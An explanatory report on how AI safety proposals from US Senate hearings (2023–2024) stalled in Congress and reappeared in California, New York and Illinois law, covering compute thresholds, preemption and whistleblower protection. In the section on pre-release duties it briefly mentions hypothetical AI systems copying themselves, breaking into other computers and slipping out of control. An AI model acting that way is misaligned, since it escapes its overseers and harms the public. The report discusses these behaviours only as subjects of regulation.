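# How AI safety proposals that stalled in Congress became state law

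## Congress, the states and the bills in question

In the United States, only state laws impose binding safety requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Between 2023 and 2026, scientists asked Congress to require safety work before these models are released and reports to the government after serious incidents, and to protect employees who raise the alarm. Congress put none of this into binding law, but California, New York and Illinois enacted versions of it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

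Most of this history concerns five bills. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care (the caution a court expects of a prudent company) to prevent catastrophic harm from their largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor, requires developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, imposes similar publication and reporting duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 follows both laws and adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of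 Representatives, would set comparable rules for the whole country and stop states from adding their own on the same subjects.

### Frontier models and the compute threshold

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A statute needs a threshold that companies can check, so legislators have set one based on the amount of computation used in training. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 covers models that are built for general output, adapt to many distinct tasks, and were trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication, and training uses enormous numbers of them to adjust the model's internal values, called weights. New York, Illinois and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act chose the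 same figure. President Biden had already used it in an October 2023 executive order, for a federal reporting rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand of them would need 58 days at peak speed, and longer in practice because real training runs never reach it. Few companies can pay for a training run of that size.

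The thresholds are based on training computation rather than danger itself, mostly because computation can be known in advance. A developer has to book the chips before training, but nobody can measure what a model is able to do until it exists and has been tested, and testers disagree. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes use of this by defining "frontier developer" to include a company that has started training a model and intends to use enough computation to cross the threshold. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, so the amount used is a rough indicator of risk.

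The computation threshold is still a proxy, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Developers get more capability from the same computation, so a model below the threshold can come to match older ones above it. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. The state laws do close one gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on an existing model) towards the total. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official could respond if training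 at 10^26 operations became common and harmless, but could not use this power to cover a dangerous model trained with less computation.

Most of these laws also sort developers by size. All three states define a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates, and apply the heavier duties to that group. The FRONTIER Act uses different thresholds, which combine revenue with spending on AI.

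### How a bill dies in Congress

Most federal bills fail without anyone voting against them. When a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to one or more committees, and each committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote. A chair who opposes the bill, or has other priorities, can leave it there. The FRONTIER Act's record up to September 2026 was typical. Six members, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and to the Science, Space and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action.

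Even that was further along than the text had been in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its predecessor, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft. Such a draft is meant to gather comments, and no committee can vote on it until a member introduces it as a bill.

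A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control in both chambers. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by its end dies. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number and goes back to committee.

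Sponsors who cannot get floor time can attach their text to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the budget or the annual defense authorization. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers trying to do this with chip export controls in November 2026. In 2025 Republicans tried to pass a ban on state AI laws this way, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

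The November 2026 midterm elections change who holds the committee chairs but leave the other obstacles in place. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans. A Democratic safety bill would therefore need at least four Republican votes to end debate, and then a Republican president's signature.

### How a state bill becomes law

State legislatures have committees and deadlines too, but in California and New York one party holds both chambers and the governor's office, so a bill that the majority wants can move through the legislature in weeks. Outside groups can also bring a legislator a bill that is ready to introduce. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a floor analysis of SB 53, lists three advocacy organisations as the bill's source. According to the same analysis, the Assembly added the Transparency in Frontier AI Act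 to the bill by amendment on 5 September 2025. The Senate had to agree to the Assembly's changes, and it did so on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

One-party control does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 after California's Democratic legislature passed it. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote, but it has not overridden a governor in more than four decades. In practice, the final negotiation over a bill is with the governor, and New York has its own process for it.

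New York's governor can veto a bill, sign it, or sign it in return for changes known as chapter amendments. According to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from a government-reform group, the governor's staff, legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors first agree on the changes in private. The governor then signs the original bill, and in the next session the legislature passes a second bill with the changes, which the governor also signs. Until then the original text is the law. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) notes that no rule requires the legislature to pass the changes, though no legislature has tested what happens if it refuses.

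Governor Kathy Hochul uses this power more than her predecessors did. Bragg and Mellins found in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) that she had amended about one bill in seven, twice the rate of the governor before her, and had vetoed about one in eight. They suggest that bargaining moved to the governor's office after Democrats took the state Senate in 2019. Republicans had controlled the chamber for most of the previous half-century and blocked bills that business disliked, so business groups turned to the governor once that control ended. Democratic legislators had enough votes to override Hochul's vetoes but had never done so when Bragg and Mellins wrote.

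Supporters of the practice see it as a way to save a bill that would otherwise fail. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, a state senator who had sponsored two heavily amended laws, told Bragg and Mellins that an amendment is better than a veto if it advances the issue. Critics answer that a partial victory leaves less energy for a second campaign, and that few people read the changes.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). The amending bill, S 8828, was introduced on 8 January 2026 and became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). It repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one, so anyone quoting the law has to know which version they are using. The RAISE Act as passed is the June 2025 text, and the RAISE Act as amended is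 the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 had passed both houses by 29 May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Before signing, he told the Daily Herald and other outlets that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation."

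### Why a state law reaches companies elsewhere

A state can regulate what happens within its borders, including what outsiders sell or offer there. The RAISE Act as amended applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so it covers a developer in Texas or London whose chatbot has users in Brooklyn. From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* more directly bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid the fee.

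California and New York are in practice too large for AI developers to leave, and the duties their laws impose are hard to confine to one state. A developer that posts its safety framework on its website for Californians has posted it for everybody. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national compliance standard.

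The Constitution limits this reach, because courts read the clause that gives Congress power over interstate commerce as also forbidding states to discriminate against out-of-state business. The limit is looser than companies would like. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states.

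### Preemption

Congress can displace state AI laws, because the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Such displacement is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer by attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, explains the forms it takes.

In express preemption, the plainest kind, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. Under Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, for example, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. A list of exceptions, called a savings clause, would let states keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on how businesses and users employ AI, their protections for minors and their control over what state agencies buy. SB 53 is already in force, so a court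 might have to decide whether it survives because its obligations are not "new" or is preempted because states could no longer "enforce" it.

Conflict preemption can override a state law even when the federal law has no preemption clause. Under the RAISE Act as amended, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Suppose Congress set a deadline of ten days and said nothing about the states. A company could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours, but it could still argue that the shorter deadline undermines a balance Congress meant to strike. This argument is usually called obstacle preemption or "frustration of purpose" (Duke University, 2022). If Congress instead forbade incident reports, no company could obey both laws, and the state rule would fall. Under field preemption, a federal scheme is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate, as the Supreme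 Court has held for nuclear safety.

A savings clause may not settle every question of preemption. Adkins and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has found implied preemption under a statute that also had an express preemption clause. Courts once presumed in doubtful cases that federal law did not preempt state law, but since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have dropped that presumption where Congress wrote an express preemption clause.

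Floor preemption leaves the states the most authority. Congress sets a minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act this way in November 2026, so far without Obernolte's agreement. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law is stronger, and that is difficult when it has a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but a smaller fine.

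Supporters of displacing state law argue that it would make the rules uniform. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presented the bill as a single national standard in place of a state patchwork. Opponents of preemption generally reply that states can try out rules before they apply nationwide, and that state officials answer more directly to voters. The three state laws on the books are similar, so state rules so far vary less than the word "patchwork" suggests, though another state could still depart from the pattern.

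### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Congress | OpenAI's Sam Altman and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urge a Senate subcommittee to regulate powerful AI models |
| 25 July 2023 | Congress | The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testify to the same subcommittee, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei |
| 30 October 2023 | White House | Biden's executive order sets a reporting rule for models above 10^26 operations |
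| 7 February 2024 | California | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | California | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 3 January 2025 | Congress | The 118th Congress ends and its unpassed AI bills die |
| 20 January 2025 | White House | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| 12 June 2025 | New York | The legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 1 July 2025 | Congress | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill |
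| 29 September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | White House | Trump signs an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws |
| 19 December 2025 | New York | Hochul signs the RAISE Act on condition of changes |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | New York | The RAISE Act as amended replaces the text of 2025 |
| 29 May 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 completes its passage through both houses |
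| 4 June 2026 | Congress | Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois | Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| 23 July 2026 | Congress | Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 3 November 2026 | National | Democrats win majorities in both chambers of the next Congress |
| November 2026 | Congress | Politico reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws |
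| December 2026 | National | Last full month of the 119th Congress, and last month before the New York and Illinois laws take effect |

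## What scientists asked Congress to do, and where each request stopped

Most of the requests went to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In 2023 and 2024 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. On 25 July 2023 the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

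The witnesses at the hearing on 17 September 2024 were AI industry insiders. Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank, had sat on OpenAI's board. William Saunders had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI before he resigned. David Evan Harris, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, had worked on responsible AI at Meta. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had been a researcher at Google.

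The three requests came only partly from scientists. Academic scientists and the heads of two AI companies asked for duties before release. A senator brought up incident reporting, and the scientists agreed with him. A think-tank researcher, a former employee and a scientist working in industry asked for whistleblower protection.

### Duties before release

Senators had already heard the idea when Bengio and Russell testified. At the subcommittee's hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license the most capable models, a rule his own company would have to follow. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. In *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the July hearing, Russell endorses third-party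 testing and licensing as ideas that the senators had already discussed.

Bengio asked for the most. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he named four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and what it can do in the world. His measures for making AI act as intended included "banning powerful AI systems that are not convincingly safe". That wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a system would stay off the market if nobody could tell whether it was safe. Bengio did not define "convincingly" or say who would judge.

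Under his more specific proposals, companies and people with access to highly capable systems would need licences. Developers would register any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They would also write a safety analysis before training, before deployment and while the model was in use, so that auditors could check it. Criminal law would restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. He wanted AI to receive closer scrutiny than drugs, transport or nuclear power. For methods that might lead a system to form its own goals, such as reinforcement learning, he suggested strict requirements or a ban until there was clear evidence of safety. Developers now use reinforcement learning on practically every frontier model, so a ban would have stopped the industry's main line of work.

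Bengio's opening statement at the hearing was milder. He asked for licences with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risk, but did not use the word "ban". Anyone checking whether a later law adopted his proposal has to choose which version to compare it with. He also told senators that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He called this his own calculation but did not explain it at the hearing.

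Russell started from the rule that makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must show that their products meet set safety criteria before selling them. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he conceded that AI has no such criteria yet. Nobody knew how to write a test that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival.

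Russell proposed basic requirements for every deployed system, which he called necessary but not sufficient for safety. A system would be forbidden to copy itself, break into other computers, help anyone build biological or chemical weapons, or defame real people. Its provider would have to be able to shut down the system and all its copies, and to do so if it started to replicate. A system that broke a rule would leave the market immediately, and its provider might also pay a fine. Seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House four days before the hearing, but Russell noted that they promised only to "give significant attention" to unacceptable behaviour.

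The threat of removal from the market was meant to make AI companies spend money on safety. Russell told the senators that startups pursuing human-level AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, far more than any agency could spend on safety. A company might go out of business if it could not sell its product until it had shown that the fault would never recur, so it would have a strong reason to find out how its system worked.

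Taken literally, though, the defamation rule would have forced chatbots off the market in 2023. Russell's testimony described ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment finding against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. He expected developers to object that they could not prevent such errors, and said this was no excuse.

Removal also works only while the provider controls the model. Amodei pointed out in July 2023 that a company running its own model can alter it or cut off a user, but can do neither after releasing the weights for anyone to download. Harris made the same point a year later and opposed any exemption for open-weight models. Russell thought that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible. As a long-term solution, he proposed computer hardware that runs a program only if it comes with proof that it is safe, which he admitted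 would be a huge undertaking.

Amodei's request was close to the professors'. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government security experts. He also warned that the science of testing was in its infancy and that rules would be a "rubber stamp" without better measurement. That complicates any duty to prove safety. Under Bengio's wording, a model that nobody can test properly could not be released. Amodei proposed funding measurement research alongside the testing requirement and keeping a power to recall models if the tests turned out to be wrong.

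The witnesses in September 2024 mostly asked for less. Toner offered six "building blocks", which Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records in full: transparency requirements, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, whistleblower protection, technical expertise in government and clearer liability. None of these would by itself stop a release. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, an account of the hearing, adds that she suggested mandatory audits for some systems and a federal authority to license the auditors. Mitchell asked for due diligence before development and documentation afterwards. She thought the law should require developers to show that they had met goals such as privacy or security, but should not dictate how they build a model.

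Saunders went further and asked for compulsory third-party testing before and after deployment, with the results shared. He favoured rules that add requirements only once tests find a dangerous capability. He wanted the government to publish those rules well in advance, because a company that has spent billions on a model will be reluctant to hold it back. Harris backed licensing, registration and liability for harm.

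The former insiders mainly offered evidence that companies set aside voluntary rules under pressure. Toner cited public reports that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Saunders said OpenAI chose release dates first and then cut safety work to meet them. Both witnesses had left or fallen out with the companies, and neither company testified that day. Their accounts still support the narrow conclusion that an internal safety process is weak when the people who run it can also waive it.

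#### The framework and the evaluation bills

On 8 September 2023, six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a short outline for a law. It was the closest Congress came to the July requests. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence. Licences would require programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents. The oversight body could enforce the rules, and people harmed by AI could sue.

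A year later there was still no bill text. At the September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal said that he would not hold witnesses to their support because "the text is important", and that he hoped to have it very shortly. That Congress ended in January 2025 without any bill text.

Other members did introduce bills on testing. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would have established in statute the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department. The institute had just signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release, and the bill would have left such testing voluntary. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024. In September the House Science Committee approved a similar one, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497).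 Neither reached a floor vote, and both expired when that Congress ended.

The first bill to require a binding check before a model's release came too late to pass. On 19 December 2024, with two weeks left in the Congress, Mitt Romney, a retiring Utah Republican, and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616). It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations, focusing on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Developers would have needed the office's clearance to deploy those models.

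Hawley and Blumenthal returned with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models above the same threshold. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill is tougher than anything the states have enacted, but it stops short of what Bengio and Russell wanted. Developers would have to submit to the tests and hand over what the department asked for, including the model's code and weights, but they would not have to pass. The department would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which would require further legislation from Congress.

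### Incident reporting

Blumenthal raised incident reporting near the end of the July 2023 hearing. Neither professor had asked for it in written testimony. He compared AI with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of accidents and failures. He said an AI company that discovered something alarming in its own system had no duty to report it and no one to report it to, and asked whether the witnesses would favour a requirement. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, all three nodded, and Bengio added "Absolutely".

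The exchange took a couple of minutes. Amodei did not think a reporting rule would hold back innovation. He mentioned that Anthropic was piloting a way to warn other companies about biological risks, which he considered related to public reporting but not the same. Russell tied reporting to his own proposal, since a regulator has to hear about a fault before it can order a recall. Nobody discussed which events would count, how quickly a company would have to report, or whether the public would see the reports.

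In their opening statements in September 2024, witnesses discussed related subjects, such as sharing test results and disclosure after deployment, but none asked for a duty to report incidents. When the request reached Congress, everyone supported it, but it therefore had no particular champion outside Congress.

The bills that followed were modest. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 4230), introduced on 1 May 2024 by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, would have created a national database of voluntarily reported AI security and safety incidents. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, where it stayed. In the House, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, sponsored the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720), with Jay Obernolte among its backers. It would mainly have directed the National Institute of Standards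 and Technology to add AI flaws to the government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities and to work towards voluntary incident reporting. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Blumenthal had asked about mandatory reporting, but neither bill requires it. A voluntary database depends on companies reporting their own embarrassing incidents, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to take part. On the other hand, firms may share more, and sooner, if a report cannot lead to a penalty. Aviation has a confidential voluntary scheme of this kind, but it operates alongside mandatory accident reporting.

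Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, the Energy Department would gather data through a test programme on how likely serious incidents are, including cases where people lose control of a system. The government would learn about risks found in testing, but it would not necessarily hear within days when something went wrong in use. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 would make reporting compulsory.

### Whistleblower protection

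Employees raised this issue before it came up in any hearing. In a letter to OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, cited a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent on 1 July 2024 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The Washington Post reported their claim that the company had illegally barred staff from disclosing safety risks.

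At the September hearing, Toner was the first to ask for stronger protection for AI company employees, one of her six proposed measures. To explain why it mattered, Saunders said that when he resigned, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed it. Anyone who refused would lose all their equity. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders asked for a clear place in government to take concerns, staffed by people who understand them and can act, and for legal protection that covers suspected risks to society as well as suspected violations of law.

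That last distinction is the most important one in the request. American whistleblower laws generally protect workers who report breaches of particular rules. Toner pointed out that, because AI is so lightly regulated, many worrying practices break no rule. An engineer who thought a model was unsafe would have to guess whether the problem was financial enough for securities laws to protect her. Blumenthal agreed that failing to develop safety features may not be illegal, so existing laws, read strictly, might not protect someone who reports it.

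Mitchell said that while working in the industry, she had to work out for herself when she could lawfully report a problem and when doing so would break her confidentiality agreement. She wanted an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions, and perhaps a briefing on whistleblowing for new staff.

Of the three requests, this one led to the bill closest to what the witnesses wanted. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with Democratic and Republican cosponsors, including Hawley. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House (H.R. 3460). The act would bar employers from punishing an employee or contractor for reporting a violation of law, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security.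 The third category directly addresses Saunders and Toner's concern, because it protects people who report a danger even when no one has broken a law.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign away these rights, which addresses the kind of agreement Saunders had faced. The bill does not create the single office he and Mitchell asked for, but it protects reports made to regulators, to members of Congress and inside the company.

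The phrase "substantial and specific" will matter a great deal if the bill ever passes. It comes from the law that protects federal employees, and it excludes general unease about a technology, a limit that employers want. But a danger from AI may be real and still hard for a researcher to specify because, as Amodei told the senators in 2023, the tests are immature.

### Where the bills stopped, and why

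None of these bills had become law by late 2026. The ones from 2023 and 2024 have expired, and those from 2025 will expire when the current Congress ends.

| Request | Bill or proposal | What it would do | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | License developers, with testing as a condition | No bill text a year later; lapsed with the 118th Congress |
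| Duties before release | S. 4178 and H.R. 9497, 2024 | Give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis for voluntary testing | Committees approved both; no floor vote |
| Duties before release | S. 5616, December 2024 | Require federal clearance above 10^26 operations | Introduced two weeks before the Congress ended |
| Duties before release | S. 2938, September 2025 | Require developers to take part in federal tests | Sent to Senate Commerce; not law |
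| Incident reporting | S. 4230, May 2024 | Create a database for voluntary reports | Sent to Senate Commerce; died January 2025 |
| Incident reporting | H.R. 9720, September 2024 | Catalogue AI flaws and develop voluntary reporting | House Science approved it; no floor vote |
| Whistleblower protection | S. 1792 and H.R. 3460, May 2025 | Ban retaliation, including for reports of lawful dangers | Sent to committees, S. 1792 to Senate health and labor; not law |

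Hawley blamed the people who control the Senate floor. In July 2023 he said he had seen plenty of talk about the big technology companies but "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote, and he put the question to the leaders of both parties. What happened to S. 4178 partly supports him. Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee, so her bill got a committee vote, but it went no further. At the 2024 hearing Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, was holding up her bills on AI in elections, which had cleared committee.

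The other common explanation was lobbying. Blumenthal said that companies always favour regulation, "just not that regulation". Harris brought quotations from chief executives asking for rules, but said their lobbyists still came to kill or weaken every AI bill. His first-hand evidence was from Sacramento, where he had watched lobbyists get "shall" changed to "may" late in the process. He gave no example of this happening to a federal AI bill.

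Hawley said the subcommittee had repeatedly heard from other witnesses that Congress should do little or nothing because the United States must not lose the race with China. Toner thought competition with China was a serious consideration but had become an all-purpose excuse. She said China regulates its own AI companies fairly heavily and faces economic trouble and a shortage of advanced chips. She added that light rules could help American companies by making customers more willing to trust their products.

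These explanations come from people who wanted a law, but some senators had doubts. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a licence would do and why existing tort and contract law was inadequate. Toner replied that nobody yet knows how courts would divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, wondered whether the government could regulate an industry without matching its expertise. Mitchell thought it could hire the experts but acknowledged that it would be competing with million-dollar pay packages. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted a national privacy law before Congress started on AI, but Congress had been failing to pass one for years.

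Nobody mentioned one obstacle, the division of work between committees. Both hearings took place in the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sends most bills on testing and technical standards to Commerce. Although Grassley became Judiciary's chair in 2025, his whistleblower bill went to the committee on health, education and labor. S. 2938 went to Commerce, whose chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, had championed a moratorium on state AI laws. So the senators who had heard the evidence could not schedule a vote on the bills.

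Bipartisan support was not enough either. At the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal held up the Kids Online Safety Act as a model because the Senate had passed it 91 to 3. That Congress ended without a House vote on the bill.

Harris did not expect the states to fill the gap completely. He told Blumenthal that licensing, registration and liability would cost too much for a state to enforce, particularly California, with its budget deficit and its concentration of AI companies. As he expected, none of the three state laws requires a licence, but his prediction was less accurate for registration, since New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that oversees them.

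## Drafting the duty before release: who is covered and what they must do

Bengio wanted governments to keep a powerful AI system off the market unless it was convincingly safe. To turn that into law, legislators must decide which developers to cover and whether to require some level of safety or only a public account of how developers handle danger. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as originally passed, forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no such ban. They require the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

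### Who is covered

All four texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the two earlier designs also set a minimum cost. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses approved, covered a model only if the computation also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as passed, set the same two conditions but counted only the final training run, excluding failed runs and experiments. The amended text, from the New York State Senate (2026), replaced these definitions with those in California's enacted law.

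| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computation | The same | A general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, whatever it cost |
| Models built from other models | A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million, is a new covered model | A model distilled from a frontier model counts if its computation cost over $5 million | The developer's later training counts towards the total |
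| Developer | Anyone who trains a covered model | Anyone who has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computation for such models | Anyone who trains a frontier model, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Who can move the line | A state agency, for the computation figures only | The legislature | The legislature, with yearly advice from officials |

Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they average 35% of their peak.

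- 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 1.75 × 10^19 operations a second
- 90 days = 7,776,000 seconds
- 1.75 × 10^19 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

The model exceeds the computation threshold in all four texts. A smaller company running 20,000 chips on the same schedule would use about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the threshold, so its model would fall outside SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act regardless of its capability. The company would need to run its chips for about 165 days to exceed the threshold.

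It could also cross the threshold later. Another 90 days of reinforcement learning on the same 20,000 chips would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations under SB 53, which counts both stages. SB 1047 was less clear, because its fine-tuning rule applied only to models already covered.

None of the texts specifies the size of the numbers used in an operation. Chips of this kind can do roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the company with 20,000 chips switched to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, it would reach 1.1 × 10^26 operations in the original 90 days. A drafter who wanted two similar companies to get the same answer would have to specify the number format.

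#### Why the $100 million test would have dated

The run with 50,000 chips uses 108 million chip-hours. At a cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the computation costs $216 million, well over SB 1047's $100 million threshold. If the price fell below about 93 cents, the same run would cost less than the threshold, and SB 1047 would not cover an identical model.

Training prices were already falling. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on SB 1047, cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. On that projection, a developer in 2029 could use three times the threshold before spending $100 million. The note adds that by early 2025 Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 on just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

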